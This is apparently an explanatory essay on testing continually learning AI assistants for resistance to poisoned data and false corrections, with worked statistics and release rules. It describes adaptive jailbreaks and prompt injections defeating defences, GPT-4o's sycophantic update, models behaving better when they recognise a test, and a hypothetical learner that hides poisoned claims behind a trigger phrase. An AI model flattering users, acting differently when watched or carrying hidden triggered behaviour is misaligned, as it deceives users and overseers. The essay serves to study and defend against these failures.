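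A tester can prepare two copies of the learner for each of 40 invented facts. For example, one copy has learned that the library closes at five, then receives a message correctly changing this to eight. The other has learned that it closes at eight, then receives a message falsely changing this to five. Both messages arrive as ordinary chat, with the same length, tone and wording. The facts need to be invented because the model's original training might otherwise favour the true answer.

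Within each pair, only the sources differ. In most pairs, the true correction comes from an account with a record of accurate reports, and the false one from an account with a record of errors. In some pairs, the tester swaps the accounts and provides an official notice that settles the matter, so that a model cannot get a perfect score by always trusting the same account.

Three imaginary learners show how to read the results:

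| Learner | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Checks the source and the notice | 80% | 15% | 65 points |

The first learner would rank highest if we tested only steerability, and the second if we tested only resistance. The difference between the two rates shows the weakness of both learners, but the report should still give each rate because the right balance depends on the use. An assistant that gives bus times can tolerate more false corrections than one that gives drug doses.

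The tester can then send false messages to the copies that accepted a true correction and count how many are needed to reverse the correction. If one message from an unreliable account is enough, a high steerability score does little to predict how the learner will behave a week later.

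## Testing on data no one has prepared for

A learner's builders can prepare for any attack they have already seen. If a test contains only such attacks, a good score may reflect general resistance to corruption, or only good preparation for this particular test. The argument for keeping part of the test secret from the builders has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders tune their systems on the attacks they know.
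2. Attackers choose their methods after release.
3. Success against known attacks is a poor guide to success against new ones.
4. Part of the test must therefore be unknown to everyone who prepared the system.

### Builders tune on what they know

Most builders of defences sensibly start from examples of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and *prompt injections* (instructions hidden in text that a model reads while working for someone else). For three of these, the builders had trained models on collections of attacks, and for another they had used earlier attacks to search for a protective instruction. Several more were detectors trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The problem is testing a defence on the same attacks or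 similar ones, which Nasr and colleagues found to be common.

Builders also decide what to measure, and they can miss a problem even when nobody is attacking. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

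The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

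The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same kind of ratings used in training. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI had admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The GPT-4o case is only a partial model for adversarial streams, because the model did not update itself while people used it and OpenAI does not mention any attack. The fault was also foreseeable. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and the company's guidelines discourage it, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Testers who had not worked on the update and who chose their own measures would have had a better chance of catching it.

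### Attackers choose after release

An attacker can study a finished system before deciding how to attack it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of advertisers who altered the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The users who corrupted Tay also found a method Microsoft had not prepared for.

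Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, for *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught more than nine in ten, which suggests that most attackers were using variations on methods already in circulation.

Piet and colleagues then had the detector label each week's new messages itself and train on those labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests. The method works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that mistakes a completely new kind of attack for a harmless message will train on that mistake. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. A full test would have to drop that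 assumption, because the detector itself learns from streamed data.

The second premise is therefore true of only some attackers. A test needs to include both gradual change, to represent attackers who copy existing methods, and unfamiliar methods, to represent those who invent new ones.

### How well known attacks predict new ones

Kang and colleagues tested the third premise on image classifiers. They trained models to resist one attack, which changes every pixel slightly, and then measured how well the models resisted six attacks not used in training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and warping. Each score below is relative to models trained on the attack being tested, so 100 means that a model did as well as the best of those.

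| Strength of the known attack in training | Score against the known attack | Average score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on the known attack also helped against the unseen ones, tripling the average score at first. But beyond a strength of 8, the model kept improving against the known attack while getting worse against the others. Someone who looked only at the middle column would have chosen strength 16 and lost almost five points against the unseen attacks.

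The gap can be far wider when the attacker adapts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of the 12 defences they tested, using methods such as reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, one of the defences trained on attack examples, the rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. For two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, the most resistant detector, still let through 71% of attacks.

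More than 500 people took part in a public competition to break the defences. On a selected subset of the tasks, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These figures are close to a worst case because they describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to a detector's confidence scores. An ordinary new attack would succeed less often. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports better results from a test that withheld whole types of jailbreak from a detector's training data. The detector was nearly perfect on withheld types that closely resembled types in the training data, and did worse the more a type's strategy differed from the rest.

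A model's ability to detect attacks can differ greatly between attack families even when it has not been trained on any attacks. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether texts contained a prompt injection. It missed 8% of jailbreaks, 31% of direct injections and 80% of one kind of indirect injection. Its average miss rate on the first two families would not have revealed how often it missed the third.

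There is less evidence from systems that learn, but it supports the same conclusion. In SafetyMix, the filter that worked best against standard trolls did worse against gaslight trolls than no filter at all. Feng and colleagues' adapter detector, which was designed for a different form of training, missed every attack. Results on known attacks predict a defence's performance fairly well against closely related attacks, poorly against unrelated methods, and worst against attacks designed around that defence. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that known attacks predict nothing.

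### Four ways to withhold data

A tester can withhold data from the builders in several ways, each simulating a different kind of surprise. The examples again use an assistant that learns from a town's residents.

| What the builders do not have | Example | Surprise it imitates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some examples from known families | New wordings of the false claim about the library's hours | A familiar attack in unfamiliar words | Any new method |
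| Whole attack families | The builders prepare for planted facts, and the test also contains mislabelled feedback | A new method of attack | Habits that run through everything one team writes |
| Data from a later period | Messages that residents send after the builders have finished | Gradual change in topics, language and methods | A sudden change, or an attack aimed at this system |
| A stream by an independent team | Another group writes everything, knowing only the policy and the threat model | People who do not think like the builders | Anything that neither team thought of |

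Withheld examples are the easiest test to set up and the weakest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much they overstate a system's performance. The study trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. It scored the classifiers by *AUC*, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

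The AUC was 0.997 on withheld examples from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one entire dataset at a time and tested on that. The change in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on the mosscap dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on safeguard. Three other language models showed a similar or larger gap in AUC.

Part of the explanation may be that classifiers learn to recognise a prompt's source. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by identifying the source, and a separate classifier could name the source 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not claim to have proved that this is the cause, because removing the 14 most suspicious features barely changed the AUC. The possibility is still a good reason not to write all of a stream's hostile items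 with one program and all of its harmless items with another. A learner might then reject the hostile items by their style and look much safer than it is.

Holding out a whole dataset from training approximates testing on data from an independent team, since most datasets have their own authors, formats and conventions. As Fomin points out, it does not simulate an attacker who adapts. It also understates how unfamiliar new data could be if the datasets were all built with the same method. The tester should therefore give an independent team the policy and the threat model but not the known data, which would lead the team to write similar examples.

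The unfamiliar data should include harmless items too. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on new subjects, such as medicine and law, separately from new formats, such as a prompt wrapped in the output of a software tool. The new subjects revealed gaps in how well the detectors interpreted content, while the new formats mainly caused false alarms because the detectors had learned to associate certain formatting with attacks. That mistake would raise a detector's score on an unfamiliar test set made only of attacks, so each withheld family needs its own closely matched harmless examples.

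### Learning new forms of harm from a few examples

A model that keeps learning might cope with a new kind of harm by adapting to it quickly. *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to measure this. It combines 84 tasks from eight kinds of source, including Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia and chat dialogues. Each task is to decide whether a text has one property, such as being sexist, threatening or toxic.

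The model first learns a stream of tasks from the larger datasets, in the order the datasets were published. It then learns a separate group of new tasks from only 16 labelled examples each. These include recognising misogyny on Reddit and hate speech against particular groups. The researchers chose the new tasks to overlap as little as possible with the stream.

The table gives average AUC for one design, in which a network generates a small adapter for each task.

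| How the model learned | Tasks in the stream, tested at the end | New tasks, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No stream | – | 0.786 |
| Stream, no protection against forgetting | 0.617 | 0.772 |
| Stream, with changes to important weights restricted | 0.676 | 0.766 |
| Stream, with changes to earlier tasks' adapters restricted | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| All stream tasks at once | 0.834 | 0.796 |

Omrani and colleagues emphasise that the best streaming method beat the unprotected one by almost five points on new tasks. It was 3.3 points ahead of the same design without a stream, but only 1.3 points ahead of a simpler adapter without one, which scored 0.806. The other two streaming methods left the model slightly worse at learning new forms of harm than if it had never seen the stream. Training on older kinds of abuse helped only a little, and only when the model retained what it had learned.

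The benchmark is a good template for one part of an evaluation, in which a model learns from a stream and then faces unfamiliar tasks with very little data. But none of its labels are deliberately wrong, so it measures how fast a model learns, not how well it resists corruption. A model that learns a new category of abuse from 16 correct labels might learn a false one from 16 incorrect labels, so an evaluation should include both tests. The datasets are public and in English, so although they were new to the models in the experiment, they would not be new to someone building a model today.

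### From Dynabench to hidden prompts

Researchers have tried for years to keep tests difficult as models improve. With *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI launched a website where people tried to fool a model, and scored the model by how easily they succeeded. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues describe the procedure in *Dynabench* (2021). A person writes an example that the current model gets wrong, and other people check that the example is valid. The collected examples become both a test and training data for the next model, and a new round begins.

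The rounds exposed weaknesses that older tests had missed. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored above 90% on the standard tests scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds. For hate speech, trained analysts completed four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each. Omrani and colleagues later included some of that material in their benchmark.

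Dynabench has two limits as a test for a model that keeps learning. Its examples fit the weaknesses of the model that people were trying to fool, so they may be easier for a different model. Kiela and colleagues began using two different models as targets to reduce this problem. The other limit is that all the data was to become public, so each round was unknown only until its release.

More recent benchmarks hide their prompts instead. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official ones for scoring. A tenth of the practice set is public. MLCommons also prepared reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for signs that developers have fitted their systems to the test.

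The newest MLCommons test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), applies hidden attacks to hidden prompts. It gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then disguised with jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may be more robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

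The benchmark keeps its exact attacks secret, but they all belong to published families, because MLCommons does not invent new families. The benchmark also excludes data poisoning and treats each request as a separate interaction with no lasting effect, so it provides no evidence about learning. It does offer an example of how to handle secret material.

### What ten clean results can prove

Suppose the tester withholds ten attack families and runs a separate stream for each, starting from the same released state. The learner passes if incorporation stays below a limit set beforehand, and it passes all ten. Let p be the share of all attack families that would make it fail. The chance of ten passes in a row is then

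(1 − p)¹⁰.

To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A learner that fails against 26% of families would still pass all ten tested about one time in 20, so ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. With one failure in ten, that limit rises to about 39%. To lower the limit to 10%, the learner would have to pass 29 families without a failure, and to lower it to 5%, 59.

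Adding more items to each family does not help much. If the tester wrote 100 wordings for each family and treated all 1,000 as independent, the same formula would give a limit of 0.3%, which would be far too low because a learner that resists one wording of an attack will probably resist most others. *MemPoison* uses families as the unit of analysis so that near-duplicates do not count as independent evidence. Families can also be less independent than they look, for example if one person wrote all ten after reading the same three papers.

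The calculation also assumes that the attacks in use come from the same population of families as the ten in the test. This is the weakest step, because nobody has a list of all possible attack families to sample from at random. Attackers don't choose at random either. If one family in ten defeats the learner, the first attacker to discover it will use it every time and may tell others. The 26% is best read as the strongest claim that ten passes could support under favourable conditions.

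### Keeping the data secret

The people who write the attacks should know the system, even though its builders must not know the data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists among its basic requirements that the attacker knows how the defence works. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an attack on MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden prompt, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it. A tester can therefore show the independent team how the learner updates and what filters it uses, without showing the builders what the team writes.

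The topics of the test items and the names of the attack families need to be kept secret, along with the items themselves. A builder who hears only that the planted claims concern opening hours could add a filter for opening hours. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (Xu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of leakage. From mildest to most serious, a model may have trained on material about the same topics, on information about the test such as the proportion of each answer, on the test items without answers, or on the items with their answers. The milder leaks are harder to detect.

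Before the run, the tester can compute a hash of the sealed files and publish it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the content, but it lets others check that nobody changed the data after seeing the results.

Each released version should get one scored attempt, which includes all the repeated runs that the tester planned in advance. If builders can submit many versions and see each score, they can tune on the secret data without reading it. They can also benefit from luck. If 20 versions are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average. The tester should also decide beforehand which technical failures justify a rerun, so that builders can't use minor problems as a reason to repeat a test that went badly.

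**Discarding the state.** A model that keeps learning will learn from a secret test while taking it, so after the run the tester deletes every copy of the model that received the stream, including its adapters, notes, summaries and saved skills. The tester cannot do this alone with a commercial service, because the provider receives every message and may store it or train on it. A contract can forbid both, but an outside tester can rarely confirm that the provider complied. Without such a contract, the tester should treat the test set as known to that provider from the first run on.

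**Retiring used sets.** Once a model's builders have seen the items in a test set, or results detailed enough to reconstruct them, the set should be treated as known data. New material is expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, note that one set of 448 expert-written questions cost more than $120,000. They also tested whether existing benchmarks could be refreshed. They trained ten models on the questions of five benchmarks, then tried 20 ways of changing those benchmarks, such as using synonyms, translating the questions or generating similar ones. Compared with leaving the questions unchanged, no method was reliably better across all five benchmarks at removing the advantage of having seen the originals. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, not attacks, but they give little reason to trust a reworded attack set. A retired set is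 still useful for training and for comparing new versions of a model with old ones.

### Objections to secret tests

If others cannot see a test, they cannot check whether the tester wrote unfair items, made scoring mistakes or favoured a sponsor. To address this, Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and measured error rates, but share the attacks, replies and human judgements only with authorised auditors and researchers. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attacks, which is less independent than a review by an outsider.

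Retiring a test set is a stronger answer, because the tester can then publish it with the replies and scores. Readers can compare the set with the hash and judge whether the items were fair. The delay is a drawback, and some material will stay private because it would help attackers. In a July 2025 talk, *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier*, Wong warned that safety tests need more dangerous material as models improve, and that academic researchers may lose access to the field.

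Withholding a family of attacks measures how a learner copes with something its builders did not prepare for. Designers cannot write attacks they cannot imagine, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that their six unseen attacks cover every possible one, but the test doesn't require predicting the next real attack. A learner that fails on several withheld families is unlikely to do well on a new one, though passing them is weaker evidence that it will, as the ten-family calculation shows.

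Testers can also look for problems that nobody has listed. In the GPT-4o case, the only warning came from people who used the model freely and felt that something was off. OpenAI has since promised to give such judgements more weight, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to consider an early trial for volunteers. To evaluate a learner, a few people could talk with both the online and the frozen copy, without knowing which is which, and describe any difference they notice. Their comments would not count towards the score, but could delay a release and suggest probes for the next test.

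The hardest objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Comparing the online and frozen runs does not remove this problem. If both copies suppress unwanted answers when a prompt looks like a test, the rate of such answers falls in both runs, and incorporation looks smaller than it is. Keeping the test secret does not remove the problem either, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

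Testers can make the model less likely to recognize a test by drawing the legitimate part of the stream from real use, with users' consent, and by choosing probes that look like ordinary requests. For example, asking for a reminder half an hour before the library closes reveals less about the test's purpose than asking directly about a planted claim. Testers can also search the replies for remarks about being tested and report results with and without the replies that contain them. If the results differ much, or if such remarks are common, a low incorporation score is weak evidence that the learner is safe.

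## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

The assistant in this example and all its results are invented. It answers questions and does small tasks for the residents of a town, and keeps one lasting state that they all share. It trains an adapter after every 100 messages and keeps a store of notes. The operator has to decide whether to let it learn from residents or release it with learning switched off.

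Before building the stream, the tester writes down the policy on unwanted content, the limits for release and the method for calculating uncertainty. The stream has 2,000 messages: 1,300 ordinary requests, 300 useful new facts, 200 true corrections and 200 hostile messages (10%). Half of the hostile messages belong to the known set and half to the unknown set, which an independent team wrote and sealed. Each set covers 50 unwanted claims, with two messages promoting each claim.

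One copy of the assistant learns from the stream, while a frozen copy keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The tester then gives a snapshot of each copy 500 probes per set, ten for each claim, and 500 legitimate tasks. Finally, the operator corrects another copy of the online learner with a 100-word instruction and ten messages, all based on the known set, and the tester repeats the probes and tasks.

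| | Frozen | Online | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted responses, known set | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| Unwanted responses, unknown set | 5% | 29% | 23% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 60% | 72% | 70% |

On the known set, incorporation (the online rate minus the frozen rate) is 16 − 4 = 12 points. Correction leaves 7 − 4 = 3 points, so steerability (the share of incorporation that correction removes) is 1 − 3/12 = 75%. On the unknown set, incorporation is 24 points and correction leaves 18, so steerability is 25%. Learning also raises utility by 12 points, of which 10 remain after correction.

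The tester also runs the stream with the hostile messages replaced by their harmless twins. Unwanted responses are then 5% on the known set and 6% on the unknown set, each one point above the frozen rate. The hostile content therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 12-point increase on the known set and 23 points of the 24-point increase on the unknown set.

The next table divides incorporation by the level of the probe. The trigger probes contain a phrase that accompanied the hostile messages.

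| Level | Probes per set | Known, online | Known, corrected | Unknown, online | Unknown, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 200 | 17 | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Action | 100 | 14 | 5 | 27 | 21 |
| Spread | 100 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Trigger | 100 | 8 | 3 | 40 | 36 |
| All probes | 500 | 12 | 3 | 24 | 18 |

The operator's correction is least effective against behaviour that depends on a trigger in the unknown set, where incorporation falls only from 40 points to 36. The overall figure of 18 points would not show this.

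### The uncertainty within one stream

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. To calculate one for the known set, the tester compares the two copies' answers to each probe. Of the 500 probes, 14 get an unwanted answer from both copies, 66 from only the online copy, 6 from only the frozen copy, and 414 from neither. The online copy's rate of unwanted answers is therefore higher by (66 − 6)/500, or 12 percentage points.

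Austin (2011), in *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, tested a formula for such pairs on simulated medical data. With b = 66, c = 6 and n = 500, it gives

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(72 − 7.2) / 500 = 0.0161,

or 1.61 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 12 ± 3.2 points, a range from 8.8 to 15.2. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two copies' answers as separate samples, the result would be ± 3.6. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing helps because two models tend to find the same questions hard, which removes part of the noise from the difference.

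The formula treats the 500 pairs as independent, which can understate the standard error when ten probes concern each claim. An assistant that has absorbed one false closing time may fail all ten probes about it. Miller shows how to adjust for such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one.

The tester can check the procedure by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) put the same 180 questions about self-interest twice to each of 40 combinations of model and settings. The two results typically differed by about 3 points, although nothing had changed. The 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance predicts. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding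 questions would have improved precision more than using a better judge.

### Why five streams give the interval to report

The interval of ± 3.2 points covers the choice of probes and the randomness of the answers, but it treats the stream and the resulting adapter as fixed. It shows how much the result might vary if the tester gave different probes to the same two copies, but the operator needs to know what the assistant will learn from messages it has not yet received.

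The tester therefore draws four more streams, each with new messages, new claims, a new order and new random seeds. Incorporation on the known set across the five streams is 7, 10, 12, 14 and 17 points. The average is again 12, and the standard deviation is 3.81. With five values, the interval is

12 ± 2.776 × 3.81/√5 = 12 ± 4.7 points,

or from 7.3 to 16.7. The multiplier 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends it for small numbers of runs because it allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation itself. The usual 1.96 would give ± 3.3, which is too narrow.

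The tester reduces each independent run to a single number and calculates the interval from those numbers. This also deals with the groups of ten related probes. Pooling all 2,500 probes would give an interval of only about ± 1.4 points, which is too narrow because the 500 probes after one stream are all part of one experiment. Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Similarly, a million data packets from one network simulation are one experiment observed a million times.

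Studies of other learning systems suggest that differences between runs can be large. The agent memory in *LifeMem* (2026) scored 44.1 with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when the task order was random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the random seed made more difference than any tested change to the data or training recipe.

For models that forecast motion, *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) attributes 65% to 91% of the variation in two measures to task order. At least 90% of that effect came from which task was first, because the smallest task was a poor one to start with. The percentages may therefore not carry over to a long stream of messages.

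Some researchers already base their intervals on the source of variation that matters. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) uses eight task orders and resamples whole orders to compute its intervals. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives one interval for variation across test items and another for variation across training seeds, and states what each holds fixed. For the town assistant, the report should lead with ± 4.7 points and can give ± 3.2 as the precision within one stream.

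More streams are also a better use of money than more probes. If the probes were independent, their noise would account for about 18% of the variance between the five results, so even unlimited probes would shrink the interval only from 4.7 to about 4.3 points. Ten streams with the same spread would reduce it to 2.7.

Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs, and this evaluation has only five. With five, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, or about 2 to 11 points. More streams from the same attack families would not show how the assistant handles other families.

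### Three rivals that one number would misjudge

Suppose three other systems receive the same known attacks. The first learns nothing. The second learns to refuse every request. The third learns the unwanted claims but rarely repeats them unless a prompt contains the trigger phrase.

| System | Incorporation, 400 plain probes | Incorporation, 100 trigger probes | Tasks completed, frozen | Tasks completed, online |
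|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town assistant | 13 points | 8 points | 60% | 72% |
| Learns nothing | 0 points | 0 points | 60% | 60% |
| Refuses everything | −4 points | −4 points | 60% | 0% |
| Hides what it learned | 1 point | 60 points | 60% | 72% |

The system that refuses everything has become useless, as its task results show, yet it ranks first on incorporation alone. Its negative score even suggests that hostile messages made it safer. The system that learns nothing ranks second and is as safe as its frozen copy, but the operator has no reason to pay for learning. It has no steerability score because there is nothing to correct.

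The third system is harder to detect because it matches the town assistant on tasks and looks much safer on plain probes. Averaging all 500 probes would not help much, because its overall incorporation is 12.8 points, close to the town assistant's 12, even though the two present very different risks. The tester has to run the trigger probes and report their results separately.

Kaplan found a real example in which the trigger was an ordinary setting. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and then measured how often the model declined to seek resources or powers that its task did not need. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which serves the same purpose as a run with harmless twins.

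When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model gave the aligned response 1.2 points less often than the baseline with reasoning on, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning off. It gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. The weights were the same whether reasoning was on or off. In a further experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift in self-interest from 21 points to 5.

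With reasoning on, Kaplan could show that the shift was within 3 points of zero. That result was correct for the setting tested but badly misleading about what the weights had learned. More probes in the same setting would have made the tester more confident without revealing the problem. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a tester should probe a reasoning model with reasoning on and off.

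Kaplan used two small models and prepared training sets, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a model that learns from a stream. The study does not establish why reasoning hides the change. Perhaps the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it.

### The report and the release decision

The tester wrote four rules before the first stream:

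- Before correction, the upper end of the interval for incorporation must not exceed 20 points on either set, because residents receive these answers until someone notices the attack.
- After correction, the upper end must not exceed 10 points on either set.
- After correction, average incorporation must not exceed 15 points at any one level.
- After correction, the lower end of the interval for utility gain must be at least 5 points.

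The table gives averages over all five streams. To keep the example simple, these averages equal the first stream's results. The calculation used for the known set's interval also gives the intervals for the other measures.

| Measure | Known set | Unknown set | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 12 ± 4.7 points | 24 ± 8.6 points | Upper end at most 20 | Known passes, unknown fails |
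| Incorporation after correction | 3 ± 2.0 points | 18 ± 6.0 points | Upper end at most 10 | Known passes, unknown fails |
| Highest level after correction | 5 points (action) | 36 points (trigger) | At most 15 | Known passes, unknown fails |
| Steerability, with range across streams | 75% (71% to 86%) | 25% (13% to 30%) | None | – |
| Utility gain after correction, all tasks | 10 ± 2.8 points | Same tasks | Lower end at least 5 | Passes |

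The operator does not release the assistant with learning switched on. After correction, the interval for the unknown set runs from 12 to 24 points, so even its lower end exceeds the limit of 10. The operator can release the frozen version, but it completes only 60% of the tasks.

Averaging the scores on the two sets would have made the system look better than it is. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, requires a passing score on every dimension for this reason. It also treats a decision not to release as worth documenting, along with the failed dimensions and the team's diagnosis. Here, the team would record that the correction works on familiar attacks and fails mainly on triggers. Because the builders have now seen this result, the next version needs a new unknown set.

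*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) uses three outcomes for a new version: release it if it meets every threshold, reject it if any measure falls below a critical line, and otherwise hold it for engineers to examine. The town's tester could hold less clear failures, where the average is within the limit but the interval extends beyond it, and run extra streams. The tester would fix the number of extra streams in advance, because adding streams until the result looked good would make a false pass more likely.

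Judging the system by the worse end of the interval means treating it as over the limit until the data show otherwise. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to tests scored by a model, and adjusts the threshold for the judge's errors. With a judge that catches 90% of unwanted responses and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, the town's limit of 10 points would become 8.5 for the judge's uncorrected scores. The paper's method tightens the threshold further because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates from a limited human-labelled sample.

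The formula for the confidence interval can change a decision. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* compares five formulas on 216 results from antibiotic trials. The new treatment met its preset margin in 170 cases with the simplest formula and in 165 with the two strictest. Five decisions depended on the formula, so the tester should choose it before seeing any results.

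### Why a pass expires

Suppose a later version passes with a new unknown set, and the operator turns learning on. If residents send 200 messages a day, after ten days the assistant will have learned from 2,000 messages, as many as the test contained. From then on, its state is outside the tested range.

A longer test stream would help, but a tester cannot easily invent a realistic year of use. A tester can fill a memory with thousands of plausible notes, but reproducing how one event leads to another is much harder. For example, a resident corrects the assistant in March, the new answer causes a complaint in April, and the complaint becomes a note that changes another answer in May. The assistant's replies influence what residents send next, so a stream written in advance will gradually diverge from real use.

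Release also changes who chooses the training data. Before release, the developer can remove harmful examples and finish with safety training. Once the model learns in use, its new training data comes from its users and the job it does, and this data may reinforce the wrong behaviour. An assistant rated on how quickly residents end a conversation could learn to discourage questions, even if nobody attacks it.

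How quickly a test result goes out of date depends partly on how the system learns. If it learns by keeping notes, people can read and delete them. If it learns by changing an adapter, a limit on those changes keeps it closer to the version that passed. Unlimited changes to the weights are harder to inspect and can take the system further from that version, so testers have less reason to rely on the original result.

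In the conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) made the same point about model cards, the documents in which developers report test results at release. Those results describe a static model and may no longer hold after the model changes. Chan added that current tests are too expensive to run continually.

### When to test again

The operator should repeat the test at fixed intervals, after large updates and after incidents. The European Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts, uses similar triggers in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it run lighter tests at chosen points, such as after a certain time or when more users gain access. They also state what conditions would invalidate their case for release, and update their risk report when such a condition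 occurs, when the model changes materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months.

Six months is too long to be the only testing interval for a model that keeps learning. At 200 messages a day, the town assistant would update its adapter about 365 times in that period. The operator can run a short test after every update and a full test every month, or sooner if the number of messages passes a limit. The full test should include new attack families and new streams that imitate recent use.

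The short test might consist of 200 fixed probes and 100 tasks given to a snapshot of the live assistant. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer and a refusal. If 14 of 200 requests change from an answer to a refusal, the share is 7%, and someone should inspect those 14. The tester also has to score correctness, because this measure misses a change from "the library closes at eight" to "the library closes at five", which are both answers.

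Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. If two versions differ on 5% of the 200 probes, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is about 4.4 points. Thirty updates that each added one point could go undetected and still add up to 30 points. The tester should also compare every version with the one that passed the release test.

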